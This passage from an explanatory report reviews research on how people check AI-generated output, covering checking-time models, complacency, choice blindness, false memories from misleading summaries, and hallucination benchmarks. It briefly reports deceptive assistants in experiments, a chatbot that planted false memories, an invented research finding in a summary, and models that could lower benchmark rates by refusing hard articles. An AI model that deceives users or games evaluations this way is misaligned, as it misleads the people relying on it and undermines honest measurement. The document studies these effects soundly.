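People can also choose to check briefly or thoroughly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this by borrowing from the theory of searching for lost objects. In this model, the chance of having found an error after *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*t*), where *t* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first minutes find the most, and each further minute finds less. The user should stop when another minute would cost more than it is likely to save, which gives

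best checking time = *t* × ln(*p* ÷ *p*₀), with *p*₀ = *t* ÷ (*L* − *R*).

*L* is the number of minutes lost to an uncaught error, and *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error the user catches. If the error rate is below *p*₀, the user should not check at all. In Lijo's example, *t* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *L* is 600 minutes, so *p*₀ is about 0.85%.

If 5% of outputs are wrong, a user in this example should check each one for about 9 minutes. A user who believes the rate is 1% would check for only 50 seconds. Errors get through in 0.85% of outputs with the longer check and 4.2% with the shorter one. The shorter check saves about 8 minutes per output but loses about 12 minutes overall, once we count the time someone spends sorting out the extra errors.

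People lose more time by being too trusting than by being too suspicious. In the same example, Lijo calculates that someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses 33.5 minutes per output, as long as the true rate is high enough that they still do some checking. Overestimating it by the same factor loses them only about 7 minutes.

The model also predicts that users who judge the error rate accurately will check less as the AI improves, but will let through the same share of errors until the AI is good enough not to check. Checking less can therefore be a correct response to a better product.

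### How a false belief lasts

A bookkeeper who mistakenly believes that 1% of entries are wrong will be slow to learn the true rate from experience if errors are uncommon. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the chance that 20 in a row are all correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so more than a third of users who carefully checked their first 20 outputs would find no errors.

If the error rate were 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), a run of *n* clean checks would still have a 5% chance of happening, so such a run can rule out only higher error rates. Lijo uses this formula to work out how many clean checks should come before a decision to stop.

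| Outputs checked, with no error found | Highest error rate that 95% confidence cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 95 | 3.1% |
| 352 | 0.85% |

Twenty clean checks are therefore compatible with an error rate near 14%, almost three times the true rate in the bookkeeper's case. The bookkeeper would need about 95 clean checks to justify stopping. These figures also assume that checking catches every error. If it catches only 80%, 20 clean checks are compatible with an error rate of about 17%.

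Most people don't record which outputs they checked. They remember that they have used the tool 20 times without a problem. If they compared only five of those outputs with the source, the other 15 seem correct because nobody checked them, and the error rate could be as high as 45%. Some errors surface without a check, such as when a supplier complains about an underpayment. But that may happen months later, and the user may blame a typing mistake.

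People who trust a tool too little tend to correct their view, because they keep checking its output and see that it is better than they thought. People who trust it too much stop checking and get no more evidence, so they are less likely to discover their mistake. This is consistent with the earlier survey of knowledge workers, in which people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking.

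Lijo tested the effect of a false belief about the error rate in an experiment with AI reviewers, which shows how the model works but provides no direct evidence about people. A Claude model reviewed 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained one wrong figure. When its prompt gave the true error rate, it looked up figures in every brief and let no errors through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so the false rate made the output worse only by reducing how much the reviewer looked up.

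### Is checking less always complacent?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to how researchers and accident investigators use the word "complacency". They argued that monitoring is complacent only if it falls below the optimal rate. An operator who watches a reliable system only occasionally may be doing what the situation requires, and will still miss some failures. They also thought that using the word put the blame in the wrong place, writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

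The simple model supports the first part of this objection. If only 2% of the bookkeeper's entries are wrong, a check is worth $3.20 and costs $5, so never checking is right. If 5% are wrong, never checking is a mistake. The bookkeeper behaves the same way in both cases, so a low checking rate alone can't show complacency.

A missed error doesn't show that someone checked too little. At a 2% error rate, a bookkeeper who checks nothing will miss about two costly errors in every 100 invoices. An investigator who looked only at those two would probably call the bookkeeper careless, although checking all 100 would have cost $500 to save $320. Even Lijo's ideal user, who knows the error rate and spends exactly the right amount of time checking, misses some errors.

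The objection applies to the 1993 experiment too. Participants whose automation varied caught more failures, but closer monitoring may have made them worse at steering or managing fuel. To say that the others monitored too little, we need to know how much their other tasks would have suffered if they had monitored more closely. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this calculation for a similar flight simulation and applies it to earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation did divide their attention less efficiently than others, which supports the charge of complacency. But they became more efficient over time, when they should have become less efficient if the automation's good record was making them complacent.

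The video experiment described earlier is an easier case. Participants who skipped the relevant passage in the longer videos saved time and lost almost no accuracy until the researchers secretly made some of the assistants deceptive. They can hardly be blamed for not predicting that, but the change shows how little protection they had once their belief about the AI became false.

Moray and Inagaki's objection doesn't justify all low checking, because a user can act sensibly on a wrong belief. If the bookkeeper believes 1% of entries are wrong, skipping the check is sensible given that belief, but the bookkeeper still checks less than the real failure rate warrants. This is complacency as defined here, whether or not the bookkeeper is to blame. If the belief rests on 20 outputs that nobody compared with the invoices, the bookkeeper has misjudged the evidence. If the software puts the invoices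 three menus away, much of the fault lies with its designers, because they raised *c*.

The right remedy depends on why people stop checking. Alberdi (2009) argues that terms like "over-reliance" can lead organizations to choose training or new procedures, which don't address every cause of the behavior. For example, users who skip checks because they take too long need quicker checks rather than reminders to be vigilant. But quicker checks must also catch errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), both source passages and AI-written explanations made checking faster, but people with the explanations were worse at detecting errors.

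### Experiments with AI-generated output

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. Recent experiments give more detail, but they test different parts of the problem.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a transformation task. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, using the kinds of errors that language models had made in earlier work. The first three values were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half.

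This made no difference to how people judged the next seven values. If a good start quickly made people complacent, those who had seen three correct values should have missed more errors afterward. But the result is compatible with the 1993 experiment. Three tables is a short record compared with the 20 minutes it took for complacency to appear in the cockpit. Participants also had no other task to do, and reliability made no difference in the 1993 experiment either when people had no other task.

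Beck and colleagues found that when people had to type in the right value for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer values and accepted more wrong ones. This fits the model, since finding an error is worth less if it creates extra work. These participants also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no worse. People with a more favorable attitude toward AI missed more errors. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect.

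The kind of error mattered more than any of these. Participants caught 82% of spelling-type errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. The source was always on the screen, directly below the value.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied more open-ended work. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made an automatic test fail in two, and had a silent error that passed the test in two. The researchers told participants that passing the test didn't guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4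 or 5 out of 5.

Some of those participants checked very little, but others ran tests that couldn't have exposed the error, or found the evidence but misread it. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

The order of the tasks gives some evidence of how quickly vigilance fades. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success might have undone the effect of the warning. This needs a larger test, because the second figure comes from only six people, and across the whole study participants did no better on silent errors after a visible failure than before one.

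The researchers also interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that an AI citing a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Several said they realized they had become complacent only after something went wrong.

Professional knowledge doesn't prevent overreliance. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). epocrates reports that participants sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they caught roughly a quarter to a third of the errors. The study shows overreliance, but not that a good record caused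 it, because every physician saw the same mix of good and bad drafts.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate question, what people learn from a record of errors. The 577 participants saw ten diagrams that an AI tool had made from written instructions, with one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively.

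If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as they had just seen, and had cared only about the expected payment, they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Actual bids were lower at every error rate, perhaps because participants had to write the instructions and might have doubted their own ability. Bids also fell by only $0.06 from the lowest error rate to the highest, compared with $0.20 in the simple calculation. People seem to adjust their view of *p* in the right direction but too little, even with a summary of the errors in front of them.

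Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. This is a little surprising, since a tool that fails at something simple might seem especially untrustworthy. If the same is true of text, a user who catches an AI changing a date in a light edit may not become more careful than one who catches it misreading a difficult contract. However, the experiment measured willingness to use the tool and gave people nothing to check.

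### From gauges to documents

A pilot has to watch instruments continuously, and it may be too late to fix a failure that goes unnoticed for a minute. A summary stays on the screen, so its reader can finish other tasks first and compare it with the source later. The competing tasks that caused complacency in the cockpit need not be a problem for a reader who sets aside time to check, though they probably are for one who has eight summaries to read before a meeting.

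The low-prevalence effect persists even when people have unlimited time to look. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older studies of vigilance used brief signals, whereas radiologists can view an image for as long as they choose. Radiologists still miss rare targets. People who compare documents probably do too, but the visual search studies above did not test them.

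Documents may also be harder to check than luggage because an error in a summary often looks like any other sentence, whereas a screener can recognize a gun on sight. To notice the error, the reader has to find the matching passage in the source and understand both. In a task with one number and one table, people caught 31% of the errors that depended on the rules, which suggests that people can look straight at such an error and accept it.

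Errors are also rarer per statement than per output. Suppose one summary in ten contains a single error, and each summary makes 20 statements. Then only 1 statement in 200 is wrong, or 0.5%. That is close to the rate in North American breast cancer screening, where about 0.3% to 0.4% of the women have cancer. Nobody has shown that the low-prevalence effect works statement by statement, but if it does, it would affect people checking even a summarizer that often makes mistakes, because few of its statements would be wrong.

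## Does knowing the material help people notice errors in it?

Knowing the material could make errors in it easier or harder to notice. The manager who wrote the clinic memo knows it said nothing about a security upgrade, so that phrase should look wrong straight away. But people may also read what they expect to see. The manager remembers writing that online booking would reopen on Tuesday afternoon, and may see that in the summary and not notice that the condition about the supplier's tests is missing.

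Knowing the material could make some errors easier to notice and others harder. It gives readers something to compare the output with, but it also makes the text more predictable, and people find errors less reliably in words they can easily predict.

Most people read the output anyway, so comparing it with what they remember takes almost no extra effort. That comparison doesn't count as a check here, but if it caught most errors, people who know their material could safely check less.

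### Proofreading familiar text

Most of the older research used spelling errors. In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy (1983) found that people with limited time caught more misspellings in familiar passages than in unfamiliar ones. A follow-up with the same title removed a possible flaw in the design and found that people caught errors faster and more accurately when they knew the text.

People read a familiar text faster, but they don't seem to be skimming it. In six experiments in *Fluent Rereading*, Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead had people read the same text four or five times and cross out the misspellings, which were different each time. Readers sped up, but they found misspellings at least as well on later readings as on the first. In *Processing Changes Across Reading Encounters*, Levy, Newell and colleagues likewise found that people read faster with practice and were no worse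 at spotting strings of letters that aren't words. These results count against the simplest version of the second prediction, in which people stop looking closely at a text once they know it.

Text that people have written themselves may be different. Many writers feel that their own mistakes are the hardest to see, and *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (Daneman and Stainton, 1993) tested that intuition with a realistic writing and proofreading task. Later evidence is mixed. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people wrote an essay, then searched for a particular letter in their own essay and in someone else's. They missed fewer letters in their own. But other experiments found that people proofread more accurately when they had already read or copied the text, while those who had composed it proofread faster but no more accurately, perhaps because they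 were so sure of what came next.

This research is only a rough guide to AI output. AI systems rarely misspell words. Their mistakes are usually in the meaning, such as "Tuesday" in place of "Wednesday", and unlike misspellings, these can look normal to someone who has never seen the source. People in these experiments were also looking for errors in wording they had seen before, while a summary puts the material into new words. The findings probably apply best to light editing, which keeps most of the user's wording.

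### When people's own answers change

Stronger evidence about changes of meaning comes from research on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that an outcome doesn't match one's own earlier choice. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as government surveillance of email.

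The researchers then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a slip of paper had come off that page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two of the three statements. The ratings were unchanged, so someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

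Participants noticed about 41% of the reversals immediately, or about 47% if we include people who said afterward that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice that it had been reversed, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals of statements they had rated at the very end of the scale. Politically active people noticed more reversals in statements about current issues than in statements about abstract principles. People who noticed a reversal almost always blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

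The effect also occurs outside moral opinions. In the first choice-blindness experiment, people looked at photos of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The researchers sometimes handed them the other photo and asked them to explain their choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of these swaps went unnoticed at the time, and 70% remained unnoticed after the experiment. Researchers have since found the effect with consumer products, political preferences and people's reports of their own psychiatric symptoms, according to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*.

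An altered survey answer resembles an altered document in some ways. Changing "forbidden" to "permitted" is the same kind of distortion as turning a conditional promise into a firm one, and the surrounding text is unchanged. The original is also out of sight, as it is when someone rereads an email after an AI has edited it.

But people would probably notice more changes in a document than in the survey. Someone who asks an AI to edit a letter knows that the words will change, while the survey participants had no reason to think a printed page would change as they held it. The participants had also chosen only the ratings, not the wording, so they may have remembered the statements less well than a manager remembers her own memo. And the experimenter restated each reversed opinion ("so you do agree that..."), which might have made participants less inclined to object. *Magic on the Menu* notes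 that the original trick with faces works better with a live experimenter than on a computer screen.

Other differences suggest that errors in AI output would be harder to notice. Participants read each statement aloud and gave reasons for their answer, which is more attention than most people give an edited email. The changes were complete reversals, while an AI's distortions are often subtler. The 47% is therefore not a usable detection rate for documents, but the study does show that people can read a statement that contradicts what they said minutes earlier and accept it as their own.

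### Summaries that change what people remember

Reading the output can also alter people's memory of the material, which makes that memory a weaker check. In 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. The estimates depended on whether the question used a verb like "collided" or one like "bumped", according to *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). Psychologists call this kind of distortion of memory by later information the *misinformation effect*.

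Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether AI summaries can have the same effect. They first measured how accurate such summaries are, using two short animated clips in which a red car hits a pedestrian at a junction. The clips are almost identical, but one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign. For each clip, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite five times each for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words (details from SmarterArticles, *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory*, 2026).

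Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors. Sixty percent added unsupported details, including extra vehicles and pedestrians, and 65% got something critical wrong. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 19 of the 20 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. These results come from one prompt, two very similar clips, and Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller, cheaper models, so they are weak evidence of how often AI summaries in general are wrong.

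In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. Some read an accurate summary, and others read one in which the researchers had changed a stop sign to a yield sign, or the reverse. Everyone then took a 12-question test with two choices per question.

SmarterArticles and Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) both report that 83.6% of answers were correct after an accurate summary and 44.8% after a misleading one. According to SmarterArticles, these figures are for the question about the sign. People remembered other things well, and 96.6% of answers about whether it was day or night in the scene were correct.

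A simple model helps to interpret the two figures. Suppose everyone either remembers the sign whatever the summary says (a share *r*), takes the answer from the summary (*f*) or guesses and is right half of the time (*g*). Then

accurate summary: *r* + *f* + *g*/2 = 83.6%

misleading summary: *r* + *g*/2 = 44.8%.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *f* = 38.8%. Because the three shares add up to 100%, *g* is 32.8% and *r* is 28.4%. If the model is roughly right, fewer than three in ten people taking the test still had a memory that could have exposed the error.

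The model also shows why the result doesn't prove that the summaries overwrote anyone's memory. Some of the 39% may have remembered the right sign until they read the summary. Others may never have noticed the sign and believed the only information they had. This difference doesn't matter for catching errors, because neither group can tell from memory that the summary is wrong.

If reading a summary has changed someone's memory of the original material to match it, checking the summary against that memory won't reveal the errors. Rereading the summary won't help either, and may make the wrong version feel more familiar.

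Neuroscience News reports that people accepted the false detail equally often whether the researchers said an AI or a person had written the summary, and regardless of how much they trusted AI. Similarly, *First Impressions* (2026) found that when people read AI summaries alongside user reviews, the AI summary often swayed even those who had marked it as unhelpful. It was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way.

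Still, the experiment measured memory, not error detection. Nobody asked participants to look for mistakes in the summary, and some may have noticed the wrong sign while reading and doubted themselves later. The researchers also planted a detail that is easy to confuse. The AI systems actually erred most often by leaving out the collision, which a viewer would be much more likely to notice, but the experiment didn't test that.

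### How long memory stays useful

Other experiments suggest that the effect is real but varies a good deal. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) used a written source, which is closer to most transformation tasks. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. The same team reports in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026) that errors in such reports can distort people's memory of the incident, and that actively reviewing the content partly protects against this.

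An experiment with 180 people found a weaker effect of misleading summaries. Participants read three articles, and some then read an AI summary or discussed the articles with a chatbot. Those who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories, but the difference could have been due to chance, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. A misleading chatbot had a much larger effect, making false memories 2.92 times as likely as reading the articles alone, according to *Slip through the chat*. Each of the five groups had only about 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of summaries.

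The delay between source and output may explain some of the variation. In the earlier video experiment, a deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points among people who had just watched the relevant passage and could watch it again. In the crash experiment, where people had waited at least a day, the gap between the two groups was 39 points. The experiments differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but 1978 experiments by Loftus and colleagues, involving 1,242 people, also suggest that timing matters. SmarterArticles reports that misleading information in those experiments did more harm when given just before the memory test than immediately after the event.

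This would make memory a fairly good check on a letter someone just wrote, but a poor one on the minutes of last week's meeting. It should also work better for the main point than for details. Someone who attended the meeting will probably remember that the team chose a new supplier, but may not remember whether the trial period was 60 or 90 days.

People may not be good at judging whether they remember material well enough to catch errors in it. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had people watch a short robbery video and write a witness statement with help from a GPT chatbot. According to Studio for Narrative Spaces' *GenAI Shapes Eyewitness Recall*, participants who believed they understood the event more clearly were more likely to trust the output of the ordinary version of the chatbot. In the survey of knowledge workers, by contrast, people who were more confident in their own ability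 reported more critical thinking. Being able to do a task may encourage people to scrutinize the output, while feeling that they understood an event may only make them more willing to accept a plausible account of it.

### People who haven't read the source

People who ask for a summary to avoid reading a document can't check it from memory. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, the science communication researcher Sam Illingworth (2026) describes how much difference knowing the source can make. He asked Claude to summarize a research paper he had written, and the summary said the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change by people in two community groups, and it had nothing to do with memory. The summary also got the year wrong.

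Illingworth says he caught the invented finding only because the paper was his. The finding contradicted the nature of the study, so he didn't need to remember a particular figure. The precise number might have made the summary more convincing to someone who hadn't read the paper. One anecdote can't show how often authors catch such errors, since an author who missed one wouldn't know to report it.

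People who haven't read the source can still notice some additions and distortions. A summary may contradict itself or include a figure that is absurd to anyone who knows the subject. If a statement seems odd, they can look for it in the source, but an omission leaves no odd statement to prompt them to look.

Knowing what a type of document usually contains helps people notice omissions a little. A tenant who asks for a summary of a lease expects to see the rent, the deposit and the notice period, and might notice if one were missing. But if the lease also has a clause the tenant doesn't expect, such as one making them pay for boiler repairs, a summary without it looks complete. A tool that shows the source passage behind each statement doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the summary contains no statement about the boiler.

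## How often do AI summaries misstate or omit what the source says?

Published error rates for AI summaries range from less than 1% to more than 70%. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tests, which vary in the length and difficulty of the source texts, what counts as an error, and whether people or automatic detectors judge the summaries. On short passages, the best models of 2025 had error rates of around 1%. On a harder set that included long and technical documents, several leading models included unsupported information in more than 10% of their summaries. These figures cover only additions and distortions. There is no comparable rate for omissions because the standard tests don't measure them.

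### How researchers score faithfulness

Researchers often split a summary into sentences or into short claims that each state one thing. A person or an AI model then judges whether the source supports each sentence or claim, and the researchers combine these judgments into one score for the summary.

The summary of the clinic memo makes four claims: the booking system will be down on Tuesday morning, the reason is a security upgrade, online booking will reopen that afternoon, and patients can phone as usual. The memo supports only the first and last. It doesn't mention an upgrade, and it makes the reopening depend on the supplier's tests. The summary scores 50% if we count claims but 33% if we count sentences, because the correct statement about Tuesday morning shares a sentence with the invented upgrade. Most benchmarks use a stricter rule, under which one unsupported claim or sentence makes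 the whole summary unfaithful, so this summary would fail.

The strict rule makes long summaries much more likely to fail. If each claim has the same chance *q* of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the share of summaries with at least one error among *n* claims is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With an error rate of 1% per claim and 20 claims, that is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

| Error rate per claim | Summaries of 5 claims with an error | Summaries of 20 claims with an error | Summaries of 50 claims with an error |
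|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 78% |

A company could therefore correctly advertise a model as 99% accurate while a critic correctly complained that nearly a fifth of its summaries were wrong. A model that writes longer summaries will also look worse on a per-summary test, even if its statements are as reliable as its competitors'.

Real errors are probably not independent. A model that confuses two people early in a summary may attribute several things to the wrong one. If every faulty 20-claim summary had four errors, a 1% error rate per claim would mean that only 5% of summaries were faulty.

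### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, publishes a widely cited ranking of AI models by hallucination rate. It gives each model a set of articles and tells it to summarize them using only the information in the text, without inferring anything. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

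Vectara's original test, launched in 2023, was fairly easy. It had about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the median article had about 217 words and a quarter had 42 or fewer. A summary of a 42-word passage has little room for mistakes. In the August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the top models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.1%, too close for the test to separate them well.

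In late 2025, Vectara introduced a harder set of more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance. The longest are 32,000 tokens long, or very roughly 24,000 words. About half of the articles are what Vectara calls high-complexity texts, such as a technical manual explaining how a chip's pins determine its startup mode.

Rates rose sharply when the new test launched. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had only just released, reached 13.6%. These models are now about a year old. Rates were consistently higher for complex articles, and generally higher for longer ones.

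If every summary had 20 claims, a rate of 13.6% would mean about one wrong claim in 140, and a rate of 3.3% about one in 600. A reader of a single summary would be unlikely to notice the difference between the two models.

A small, cheap model did better than much more capable ones, possibly because the stronger models, several of which reason at length before answering, draw more conclusions of their own. The instructions forbid inference, so even a correct conclusion could count against a model. Longer summaries could also raise the rate, although the instructions limit each summary to 20% of the article's length. Vectara reports average summary lengths alongside the rates to give this context.

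A model can also lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, because Vectara counts only the articles the model summarizes. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarized at least 95%.

Vectara has a commercial interest in showing that hallucinations are still common and that its detector can find them. It also keeps the articles private, which prevents companies from training their models on the test but also stops outsiders from repeating it. Neither point shows that the rates are wrong. The bigger question is how often the detector makes mistakes.

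### How far automatic judges can be trusted

A detector's *balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries it flags and the share of faithful ones it passes. Random guessing would score 50%.

Even a fairly good detector of unfaithful summaries can distort an error rate. Suppose one catches 70% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. If 5% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, the detector will flag 8.25% of all its summaries, which overstates the error rate, and more than half of those flagged will be faithful. If 20% are unfaithful, it will flag 18%, which understates the rate.

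Some of the strongest evidence against relying on detectors comes from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li et al., 2025), a study by Vectara's own researchers and colleagues at several universities. They collected ten AI models' summaries of 75 short passages, 750 in all. They chose passages on which popular detectors disagreed, because human review adds little where every detector already finds the error.

Eleven annotators marked suspicious stretches of text in the summaries and explained what was wrong with each. Most were specialists in hallucination detection, and half had published on it at major conferences. At least two people annotated each summary, using a tool that highlighted the sentences in the passage closest in meaning to the text they selected. They labeled text "unwanted" if it was a clear hallucination that contradicted the passage or had no basis in it or in general knowledge, "benign"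 if it was clearly absent from the passage but true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept, and "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination.

The annotators first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first round, alpha was as low as 0 for some batches. After discussion, it reached 0.749 for summaries that were either fully consistent or unwanted, but adding the benign category lowered it to 0.679. So specialists often missed hallucinations that a colleague found, even with a purpose-built tool and passages of a few hundred words.

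The best automatic detector had a balanced accuracy of 62.31% against these human labels, and many scored close to 50%. Most detectors erred mainly by labelling unwanted hallucinations as consistent. These results cover only hard cases, which some of the detectors helped select by disagreeing on them, so the detectors look worse here than they would on ordinary summaries.

On a broader mix of four datasets, Tamber and colleagues found that the open version of HHEM averaged about 66% balanced accuracy on whole summaries, while the best general-purpose AI judge, GPT-4o, averaged about 77%. Vectara now uses a commercial version of HHEM for its leaderboard, but on FaithBench this kind of detector scored only slightly higher than the open version (55% compared with 52%).

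Tamber and colleagues then built a better judge, FaithJudge, which gives an AI model other summaries of the same article, with the annotators' labels and notes, before it judges a new one. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Without the examples, o3-mini scored 68.8%. The improvement is large, but the method works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated, so someone with a new contract can't use it.

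The annotated examples also make the rankings more accurate. When Tamber and colleagues counted every kind of hallucination, the original Vectara leaderboard ordered 16 of the 45 possible pairs of ten models differently from the human labels, while FaithJudge misordered only six. Bao and colleagues had earlier described the leaderboard's order as generally close to their own, so there is some dispute about how far to trust even its rankings.

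The choice of judge affects a system's measured hallucination rate more than its ranking. Tamber and colleagues had three AI models judge the same 511 responses from each of several systems, including summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses. The judges flagged 29, 64 and 94 of o3-mini's responses, so its measured hallucination rate ranged from 6% to 18%, but it ranked first or second with all three judges.

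Google's FACTS benchmark includes a test of whether a model's answer stays within a long document the user supplied. According to Tamber and colleagues, this test used three judges from competing companies (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) so that no model could gain much by favoring its own output. Using more judges doesn't always improve accuracy. When Tamber and colleagues had several models vote on the FaithBench summaries, the vote was slightly less accurate than o3-mini alone, though voting helped on another set of summaries.

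The instructions given to a judge can also affect its accuracy. In the FaithBench study, four OpenAI models were all less accurate with a step-by-step prompt from FACTS than with a simpler one. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends caution about the exact FACTS rankings until researchers with no ties to an AI company have replicated them. Google does keep part of the test private so that companies can't tune their models to it.

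The table below shows how much the rate depends on the test.

| Test | Source texts | Judge | Share of summaries with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's original test | About 1,000 articles, with a median length of 217 words | HHEM | 0.6% to 1.1% for the top models in August 2025 |
| Vectara's newer test | More than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens | HHEM | 3.3% for the best model and 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 |
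| FaithJudge, ordinary articles | 150 articles on which at least one earlier model had hallucinated | o3-mini with annotated examples | 7% to 15% across 12 models |
| FaithBench | 75 short passages on which detectors disagreed | People | 40% to 73% across 10 models, counting only unwanted hallucinations |

Vectara's newer test is probably the most useful of these for deciding whether to check a summary, because it includes long and technical documents and wasn't limited to cases where models or detectors had already had trouble. But its rate could be much too high or much too low. FaithBench has the most trustworthy labels, though its rate is the least representative.

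### Human labels miss errors too

Researchers usually treat human labels as the standard for testing automatic judges, but in most faithfulness benchmarks an annotator gives one verdict on the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether annotators fail a summary for a single unsupported sentence or pass it if most of it is right.

Five AI models each judged every sentence in the summaries from four benchmarks. Two methods then combined each model's judgments into a score for the whole summary. The strict rule gives 0 if any sentence has an error, while the average gives the share of sentences without errors. A three-sentence summary with one error therefore scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the average. The average matched the human verdicts better than the strict rule for all five models on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on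 the other two.

Errors by the AI judges could also explain this pattern, because a single false alarm fails a summary under the strict rule but lowers the average only a little. To rule this out, the researchers labeled 492 sentences by hand and calculated how many mistakes the judges could make before the comparison became invalid. All five judges stayed below that limit.

A more direct test is to look for errors in summaries that people had labelled "faithful". The researchers picked out those in which all five AI judges had flagged at least one unsupported sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator compared a sample of the flagged sentences with the source and confirmed that 61 of 78 were unfaithful. This suggests that on the worst benchmark, roughly three in ten summaries that people had labelled faithful contained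 an error. That figure is very approximate because the sample included no more than 28 sentences from any benchmark.

Some of the mistakes were minor, such as website text that had ended up in reference summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. Others swapped one person or attribute for another, or overstated what had happened.

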